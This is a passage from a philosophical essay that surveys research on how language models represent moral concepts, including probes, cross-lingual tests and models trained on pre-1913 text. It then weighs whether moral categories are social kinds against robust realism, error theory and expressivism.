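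The base models already had this structure, so it must come from ordinary text. Later training made the structure sharper for care in a small Llama model but weaker for all five concerns in a small Qwen model.

These directions distinguish one moral concern from another, not right from wrong. Someone who thought sanctity had no moral importance could still distinguish a story about desecrating a grave from one about cheating at cards.

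### From abstract values to particular cases

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's abstract representation of a value also applies to concrete events. For each of ten values, including equality, integrity and courage, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 800 sentences, half of them relevant to the value. They trained probes on explanations of these sentences, in which GPT-4o had scored every word for relevance. Then they applied the probes to stories, news articles and explanations of decisions. In all six models they studied, the probe for a value responded more strongly to passages about that value than to passages about the others. For example, a probe for curiosity can detect it in a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, even if the word "curiosity" never appears.

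Steering changed the models' judgments about concrete events and their choices between two actions, but not their judgments about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may serve as "stable anchors". However, the models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, whereas the researchers had kept only those concrete cases on which a model was fairly undecided. This could also explain the difference, because undecided judgments are easier to change.

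Some of the ten values, such as rest and satiety, are hardly moral. Because GPT-4o wrote and labelled much of the material, the experiment partly measures whether other models' concepts of each value match GPT-4o's.

### Structure that models share

Independently trained systems often arrange concepts in similar ways, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys the evidence. If a language model places "cat" near "kitten" and far from "truck", an image model tends to arrange pictures of cats, kittens and trucks in the same way. One team cited in the survey used only these internal arrangements to match pictures to ten categories, without training on labelled pairs, and got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

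Ramidi and Scharp think some researchers are unjustified in concluding that the shared structure belongs to a fundamental, "Platonic" level of reality. The structure could also come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments people live in on Earth. These alternatives are especially hard to exclude for morality. Photographs and text are two fairly separate sources of information about cats, but wrongness has no comparable second source, because people choose the examples and supply the labels.

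The best evidence that moral concepts in particular share a structure comes from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which trained probes for six moral concerns on three open models. Cosine measures the similarity between two directions, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the smallest model, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. So the moral directions have something in common, which appeared within the first few thousand training steps.

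That common part might be the beginnings of a general moral category. But moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the probes may be detecting emotion instead. Testing this would require sentences that are just as upsetting but have no moral content, such as descriptions of earthquakes.

### Three readings

A language model that represents a moral concept may have learned one of three things, each of which leads to different predictions. It might have learned to represent a mind-independent property, much as it can learn from text that ice floats. It might have learned to represent a social kind that shared norms sustain, such as promise-breaking. Or it might have learned only which words and sentences people tend to put together.

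| | Mind-independent property | Social kind | Regularities in talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and cultures | The same verdicts everywhere, apart from errors | Different verdicts where practices differ, fitting the local practice | Verdicts that vary with wording and with the amount of text in a language |
| Texts from different periods | Different verdicts only where one period was mistaken | Verdicts that change with the practice, even if the words stay the same | Verdicts that follow each period's stock phrases |
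| Unfamiliar cases | Correct verdicts even where no community has a norm | Success where existing norms extend to the case | Failure when the wording is unusual |
| Models trained on different data | Broad agreement | Agreement where the data come from similar practices | Agreement where the texts use similar phrases |

The predictions in the table are less distinct than they look. Everything a language model learns about morality comes through human writing, so even someone who thinks wrongness is mind-independent should expect models to copy people's mistakes. The practice of promising also helps shape how people talk about promises. One reading needn't fit every moral category, either. A model could track a social kind when it classifies thefts but not when it classifies acts of cruelty, which don't depend on norms.

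### Languages and cultures

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four datasets contains judgments that researchers collected separately from speakers of each language. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

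If the models had learned each community's practice from its own writing, their Hindi answers should fit Hindi speakers' judgments about as well as their English answers fit English speakers', but they clearly don't. Bad translation can't be the reason, because nobody had translated these cases, and *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* also argues that translation preserves moral content. A more likely reason is that models learn from far more English than Hindi. The talk reading predicts this gap most directly, but a model with too little Hindi text would also learn a Hindi-speaking community's practice badly.

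The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. In every language except Hindi, the explanations relied most on utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences. Farid and colleagues based this result on one model's explanations, which another model classified, and they connect it with a Western style of moral reasoning. A moral realist might take the similarity as a sign of convergence on the truth, but the model may have learned one community's way of arguing and used it in every language. This would fit the social-kind reading too, if the practice it learned was mainly that of people who write in English online.

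### Texts from different periods

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained only on Polish writing published before 1918. One of them continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote an imitation demographic report, which listed 700,000 foreign Jews in a province and, three lines away, a total of only 82,000 for the whole province. When given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

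The invented statistics fit well with the view that the model learned how people talk, because it had learned how such reports sound without keeping track of their content. But a social practice of contempt also produces stock phrases, and a moral realist can simply say that the writers were wrong and the model copied them.

A better test uses a case that people of both periods could describe in the same words. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases, prepared from old opinion polls. One asks for a verdict, with a reason, on a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Yakura and colleagues put these cases to GPT-5.5 and to Talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1930. If the two models disagree, changes in the vocabulary of the question can't explain it. Other differences between the models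 might. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable, and Yakura and colleagues point out that no available pair of models differs only in the date of its training text.

### Unfamiliar cases

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, studied whether models can recognise moral concerns in new sorts of text, using 16 datasets that included tweets, arguments, questionnaires and ethnographic records. On new sorts of text, asking a general-purpose model to score all the concerns at once worked better than using models trained on labelled examples. One ethnographic passage describes Dogon villagers in West Africa who mute their differences to keep relations smooth. Both the experts and the model connected this with cooperation within a group.

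This is evidence against a crude version of the talk reading, on which a model only recognises familiar phrases. Farid and colleagues also found evidence against it when they traced one model's English answers back to its training data and only about 3% of the text matched word for word. But the ethnographers had already described Dogon life, and a model can recognise their description of a practice without being able to predict what the villagers would condemn next.

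Dilemmas with rising stakes show how consistently a model applies its moral categories. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas, each with five steps. In one illustration, someone desperate for money finds a wallet, a stranger claims it, and the stranger then pulls out a knife. The researchers scored how often each model chose a value when it was at stake, from −0.5 for never to +0.5 for always. The score for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in every model. Scores for other values changed more. Gemini's score for fairness, for example, rose from +0.026 to +0.182.

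The stability of care is to be expected if harm matters whatever anyone's norms are, but also if most communities condemn harm and developers train their models to avoid it. Wu and colleagues also found that the models' preferences could be circular, like those of a person who ranks care above fairness, fairness above loyalty and loyalty above care. This is evidence that the models were not applying one consistent ranking, though a community's practice may not contain one either.

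Odd combinations of content and wording can also reveal what a model has learned. People call deeds, sentences and watches "good", but they judge these kinds of goodness separately. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences about good and bad deeds and added grammatical mistakes to some of them. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In one small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave a grammar score of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to +10, to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

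This seems to support the talk reading, on which a model might confuse the different things people call "good", but the confusion went mostly one way. The same model's *moral* ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and hardly responded to grammar. The confusion remained when Cho and colleagues used sentences that were equally predictable to the model, so unusual wording didn't explain it. Learning from text doesn't make this confusion inevitable, since closed models, such as those from OpenAI, didn't confuse morality with grammar in this way, although some confused it with price.

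None of these studies quite shows whether a model has learned a social kind or only a regularity in how people talk. One test would be to describe an invented society in plain words, for example one in which each tribe in a valley grazes its cattle on its own side of a dry river bed, and ask the model what will happen after a herder crosses the river bed. A model that had learned how property works should predict quarrels, guards and perhaps retaliation, even if the description never mentions property or theft.

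### Models trained on different data

Yu and colleagues studied models from American, French and Chinese developers and found separable moral directions in all of them. These findings are only partly independent, because developers in different countries collect much of the same web text. Reblitz-Richardson's three models came from one laboratory and learned from similar collections of text.

Historical models would allow a stricter comparison. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They also took the answers for its later training from documents of the period, to keep modern language out. Researchers could compare moral directions in this model with those in a model trained only on recent text. If the two closely agreed about broken promises and theft but not about women's work,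 the pattern would be what a changing practice with a stable core would produce, though a moral realist could answer that the core is what both periods got right.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is organised. For example, a room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, sum up almost everything about them that matters elsewhere. Wentworth suggests that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines would find them useful too.

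A socially sustained pattern can satisfy this hypothesis. Ownership of a field summarises many facts about who ploughs it, who sells the crop and who gets chased away. A Martian trying to predict what farmers do in a society with property would have good reason to form the concept of property. Learners would then converge on that concept because they had observed similar institutions.

It is less clear that wrongness in general would qualify. If people's belief that an act is wrong predicts blame and concealment, rather than the act's actually being wrong, then the useful concept is "people here condemn this". A Martian could learn that concept perfectly and still have no opinion about whether the condemned acts are wrong.

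### A dated record

A language model trained on text from 1913 would still give the right melting point for lithium. What it learned about a social kind, though, can become inaccurate because people change. It may describe very well the rules that a respectable married woman was expected to follow in 1913, but those rules no longer apply.

The date on such a record can be misleading. Most of the text that Luo and colleagues used comes from the nineteenth century, and nearly 98% of it from Harvard's collection of digitised books. Their model is therefore a record of what people printed, and what a library kept, over several generations. Text written after the cutoff date can also get into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name who was the American president in 1936, six years after its training text was supposed to end.

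Present-day models contain information about older practices too, but they don't easily stop reflecting newer ones. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose was not enough to make it write in period style. In *Chronologic* (2026), Kimi K3, a large modern model, scores 94.4 for historical knowledge, compared with 20.3 for Talkie's base version, but Talkie scores higher on human-judged authenticity, by 32.6 to 24.0. A modern model may therefore know a lot about a past period without writing like someone who lived in it. If asked whether an act is wrong, it will probably answer from the practice of its own time unless someone specifies another.

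### Models that change the practice

People now consult models about what to do, so a model may alter the moral practice it learned from, as psychiatric categories can alter patients. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people in Britain and the United States worked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, talking with the model and trying to predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Sessions typically lasted about 22 minutes.

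The experiment shows that a short encounter with a model can change what people believe about other people's values, and such beliefs help to hold norms in place. It doesn't show that anyone adopted a new norm, because the participants changed their minds about the past rather than about people today, and the researchers measured the change immediately afterwards. If thousands of couples ask the same model whether they may invite someone to the wedding but not the dinner, they will get similar ideas of what guests expect, and many will act accordingly. An out-of-date model might help preserve a custom that people were ready to drop. A newer one might help end it by assuring people that others are ready to drop it too, as the pledges against foot-binding did.

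If moral categories are social kinds, language models that change people's moral opinions would also be changing some of the categories themselves, such as what counts as an insult to a guest. If those categories are mind-independent, the models could change only the opinions.

Either way, later models will learn from what these people write and from text that earlier models wrote, so agreement between models will be weaker evidence that they have each found the same thing in the world. This problem already affects test materials, since GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas that Wu and colleagues used and Anthropic's Claude wrote the sentences for Reblitz-Richardson's probes. Anyone studying the practice as it was before people consulted models about it will have to keep later text out of the archive, as Luo and colleagues had to remove modern library stamps from books printed before 1913.

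## If moral categories are social kinds, what follows for moral realism?

Suppose that a language model, or an anthropologist new to a village, learns to predict a great deal from whether an act is a theft or a broken promise. Some people would take this as evidence that morality doesn't depend on us. The following argument is meant to block that conclusion:

1. A category that supports good predictions probably picks out a real kind.
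2. Some social kinds are real, and the categories that pick them out support good predictions.
3. So a moral category could support good predictions and pick out a social kind.
4. So the success of those predictions does not by itself support mind-independent moral realism.

### Testing the steps

Premise 1 applies only if the moral category itself supports the predictions, but people's *belief* that an act is wrong may be all that predicts blame. The argument therefore works best for categories such as theft, which have effects beyond blame.

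*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) raises a different doubt by suggesting that moral terms pick out kinds that matter normatively rather than for causal explanation, so moral theory must find their boundaries. Injustice could then be a proper moral category even if unjust acts had no effects in common. But anyone who accepts this has even less reason to treat successful prediction as evidence for mind-independence.

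One could object to premise 2 that Mason removed a reason for thinking social kinds unreal without showing that they are real. But the argument doesn't depend on whether they are, because money plainly supports predictions. If money isn't a real kind, it is a counterexample to premise 1, and good predictions aren't a reliable sign that something is real, let alone mind-independent.

The weak point is the move from 3 to 4. An observation can support one explanation even if it is compatible with another. A wet street is evidence of rain, although someone may have washed it. Suppose we start by giving equal probability to three views: that a moral category picks out a mind-independent kind, that it picks out a social kind, and that it picks out nothing. Suppose also that predictions have an 80% chance of succeeding on either of the first two views and a 20% chance on the third. If they succeed,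 the probability that the kind is mind-independent becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 0.44

This is up from 0.33, so the success does support mind-independent realism, by making it less likely that the category picks out nothing. But the probability that the category is a social kind has risen by the same amount. The argument therefore needs the further premise that success is no more likely if the kind is mind-independent than if it is social. Its conclusion should be only that success doesn't favour mind-independent realism *over the social-kind view*.

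A realist might reject the new premise because unconnected societies often have similar moral rules, which we would expect if they had discovered the same truths. But matriliny also arose independently in several places, and nobody thinks those societies discovered a truth about descent. People everywhere need to cooperate, and that gives them a reason to forbid theft whether or not theft is wrong independently of what they think.

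Successful prediction would count *against* mind-independent realism only if success were more likely on the social-kind view, and nothing in the argument shows that it is. A critic could add that we shouldn't believe in moral facts if shared norms already explain everything we observe. David Enoch, a leading defender of mind-independent realism, rejects this principle. *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* compares moral truths to numbers, which some philosophers believe in because science can't do without them. On this view, moral truths are indispensable for deliberating about what to do, even if we don't need them to explain anything. Enoch's realism therefore isn't weakened if predictive success has a social explanation. Such an explanation is more of a threat to Sturgeon's realism, because he defends moral facts by what they explain.

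### Would real moral kinds be enough for realism?

A naturalist may reply that realism requires only that moral kinds are real and that people can learn about them. Pettit (2024) takes roughly this view in *The Birth of Ethics*. He holds that desirability and responsibility are genuine properties but may be inherently anthropocentric.

Pettit argues for this with a story about an invented community called Erewhon. Its people can cooperate and use language, but they are mostly self-interested and have no moral concepts. As they learn to make commitments to one another, they come to need a notion of what is desirable from everyone's point of view. A review in Australian Book Review compares this to the story that people invented money because barter was inconvenient. There were probably no barter societies like the ones in economics textbooks, but the barter story still helps show what money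 is.

McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Counterfactual genealogy and metaethics in Pettit's The Birth of Ethics*, doubt that Pettit's story of Erewhon can show what our moral words refer to. Suppose someone in Erewhon says, "I see that this is desirable from everyone's point of view, but is it morally desirable?" If that question makes sense to her neighbours, then Moore's doubt about identifying goodness with a natural property arises in Erewhon too. If it doesn't, their concept may differ from ours.

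They also compare moral talk to religious talk. A naturalist can explain why people talk about gods without supposing that gods exist, but the talk is still about gods. This is a serious problem for quick arguments that moral categories are social kinds. Shared norms may explain why a village condemns theft, but it doesn't follow that the villagers are talking about their norms when they call theft wrong. A defender of the social-kind view also needs an account of reference, such as Haslanger's claim that people can be mistaken about what their own words refer to.

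### What people treat as wrong

Robust realists, who think the basic moral truths are mind-independent, would object that the social-kind view describes what people treat as wrong rather than what is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch, Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit are among those who think that an account that makes moral facts fundamentally dependent on us is no longer about morality.

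Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, supports this with a joke he borrows from Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. Enoch finds nothing funny about a man who is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. He infers that we don't think the wrongness of slavery is about us in the way that the child's dislike is about him. A joke about a convention is more like the spinach joke, as when a Frenchwoman says she is glad she wasn't born in England because she would have driven on the left, and that's the wrong side.

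Enoch also asks what would be true if our practices were different. If we all wore top hats and thought they were cool, they wouldn't be out of fashion. But he thinks discriminating against women would still be wrong even if we all approved of it.

Someone who thinks wrongness is a social kind can agree about discrimination, because she can apply our category to societies with other norms, as Epstein does with *war criminal*. But the Frenchwoman could apply "the wrong side" of the road to England in the same way, and we would still laugh at her. So a defender of this view has to explain why we readily apply our moral categories to everyone but apply our traffic rules only at home.

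Husi argues in *Money and Morality* that people can systematically misunderstand a practice and miss that it is social. He rejects the division between a merely social morality and a true one behind it: "The real thing is the social thing." Suppose everyone in a town believed that God had fixed the value of gold coins. They would be wrong, but their coins would still be money and still buy bread. Similarly, people might think of morality as eternal when it is a set of norms they hold one another to. So morality may not be mind-independent even if it seems to be. But some mistakes leave a word with nothing to refer to, as with "witch", and Husi's comparison doesn't establish whether the mistake about morality would be of that sort.

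Enoch himself says his tests show only what status people intend their moral claims to have. Many religious people think their doctrines would be true even if everyone stopped believing them, but that doesn't make the doctrines true.

Robust realists can also accept much of the social-kind view. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch notes that as a realist he claims only that *some* moral truths are perfectly objective. He could agree that a village's norms determine who is dishonoured and who counts as a thief, while holding that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on any norm. To refute him, a critic would have to show that even the most basic moral truths depend on practice.

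### What does knowing what is wrong give us?

Knowing what counts as money does not by itself give anyone a reason to want it. A castaway who never expects to leave her island may know what makes her banknotes money and still sensibly use them to light a fire. In a town she would have a reason to keep them, because she wants bread and the baker accepts banknotes. If wrongness is also a social kind, perhaps knowing that an act is wrong gives a person a reason to avoid it only if avoiding it will bring something they want, such as their neighbours' trust.

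Debt may be a better comparison than cash. Husi notes that the German word for debt also means guilt, and that John Stuart Mill thought a duty could be exacted from a person like a debt. If I owe a friend twenty dollars, I seem to have a reason to pay her even if I would rather keep the money and she has forgotten the loan. The rules of money explain how much I owe and what will settle it. They don't obviously explain why I should pay, and many people would say that my reason for paying is already a moral one.

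Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce hold that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true. Mackie thought that no practice could make them true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that moral requirements would have to give people reasons independent of their desires or purposes, and that nothing in the natural world could do this. An error theorist could still accept everything sociologists say about moral practice. Mackie could grant that the norms against theft are real, that economists can study them, and that breaking them usually has bad consequences, yet deny that theft is morally wrong, much as we deny that there were ever any witches.

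One reply is that conventions themselves provide reasons. The Blog of the APA's *Doing What's Done* (2025) argues that we have reason to follow local manners simply because they are the local manners. It still seems important for a foreign guest at dinner to learn the customs, even if nobody would take a mistake as a sign of disrespect. Woods, in *The Authority of Formality*, argues that etiquette and morality share an important sort of normativity because both are social standards that give people a distinctive kind of reason.

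This is plausible for table manners, but it makes the reasons depend on the local standards. In the city that burns prisoners, custom would give a citizen some reason to join the crowd. Woods could say that better reasons outweigh it, but if those reasons come from the prisoners' pain, they don't come from the practice.

Pettit connects reasons with commitment. In *Reply to critics the birth of ethics* (2023), he argues that people in Erewhon invite others to rely on them when they avow what they value. Someone who then acts on a conflicting desire fails to be the person she presented herself as. This explains why she should keep to values she has committed herself to. The explanation is less helpful for someone who never made the commitment, or who openly commits herself to cruelty.

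Idealising the practice doesn't obviously help either. Suppose wrong acts are those that a perfectly informed and impartial observer would disapprove of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act may also have the property of being one that drunken Vikings would cheer. Calling the first property "wrongness" doesn't explain why it should matter more to us than the second.

Even if wrongness were a property independent of human minds and practices, we could still ask why anyone should care about it. Robust realists answer that part of what it is for an act to be wrong is that people have a reason to avoid it. They are entitled to say this, but Mackie found it incredible. Successful predictions would not help to settle the matter, because a thief's neighbours could predict his arrest without knowing whether he had a reason not to steal.

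Saying that people ought to follow a norm doesn't show that the norm has authority over them, because what "ought" means depends on the context, as McPherson and Plunkett (2024) observe in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*. For example, chess players say that one ought to protect one's queen, but someone who is losing to a child on purpose may have no reason to protect it.

### Do moral terms pick out kinds at all?

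Expressivists reject the argument's assumption that "wrong" is a category like "money". On their view, someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not classifying it. A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.

An expressivist can easily explain why moral talk is useful for prediction. If a villager says that breaking promises is wrong, a stranger can infer that the villager disapproves of it and will probably avoid people who break promises. The village's norms may form a social kind even if the word "wrong" doesn't name one. The expressivist can also explain why someone can know that her neighbours all condemn an act and still wonder whether it is wrong, since she can know this without condemning the act herself.

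Moral words also occur in sentences that don't express disapproval. Someone can say, "If stealing is wrong, then getting your brother to steal is wrong," without disapproving of stealing. Yet if she adds that stealing *is* wrong, it follows that getting your brother to steal is wrong. This is hard to explain if "wrong" only expresses an attitude, a difficulty philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem.

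Simon Blackburn has tried to solve this problem as part of his quasi-realism, which aims to justify talking as realists do without accepting their metaphysics. A quasi-realist can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because she disapproves of cruelty even there. She therefore passes Enoch's test about changed practices. But the more of the realist's sentences she accepts, the harder it is to say where she and the realist disagree.

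### Which disagreements are about the word "realism"?

Philosophers who accept the same account of what makes acts wrong can still disagree about whether it is a form of realism. For Copp, an act's wrongness depends on which moral code would best serve a society's needs and values. Elizabeth Tropman proposes that a moral fact is objective unless it depends *only* on someone's attitudes toward the act or its moral status. Copp's moral facts seem to be objective by that standard. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, requires that a full account of a moral fact mention no attitudes. Copp's moral facts seem to fail this test because his account mentions a society's values.

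Taylor (2023), in *Substantive Social Metaphysics*, quotes Stephen Finlay's conclusion that views called "realist" share only "some kind or other of independence from people's attitudes or practices". Taylor argues against using mind-independence to decide which questions are worth investigating, since many good questions about society have answers that depend on minds, and suggests using explanatory power instead. That standard would make moral kinds a proper subject of study, but it wouldn't show that they have authority over anyone.

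It is more useful to ask what each side would say about particular points.

| | Are some moral claims true? | Do the basic moral truths depend on attitudes or practices? | Does wrongness give people reasons whatever they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-kind naturalist | Yes | Yes | Naturalists disagree |
| Robust realist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Error theorist | No | There are none | Moral talk implies so, but nothing is wrong |
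| Quasi-realist | Yes | No | She can say yes |

The naturalist and the robust realist give different answers in the second column, so their disagreement is not only about whether the naturalist's "yes" in the first column deserves the name "realism". They could avoid that dispute by using different terms. The quasi-realist gives the same answers as the robust realist, so any difference between them must lie in what they mean by those answers.

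The naturalist's disagreement with the error theorist may be partly verbal. The philosopher David Lewis thought Mackie was right, strictly speaking, that nothing could meet the conditions for being a genuine value. But he also thought that, loosely speaking, something that met them imperfectly might deserve the name, and that the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was mainly a matter of temperament. An error theorist and a naturalist could then agree about which norms exist, what they do and which reasons people have, and disagree only about whether to keep calling theft "wrong".

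The question about reasons remains whichever word they choose. A citizen of the city that burns prisoners might know that its norms permit the burnings, enjoy them and have nothing to gain by stopping one. If she could untie a prisoner without anyone finding out, a robust realist would say she has a reason to do it, whatever she wants. Mackie would say she has no such reason. A naturalist who thinks wrongness is a social kind still has to decide which of them is right.
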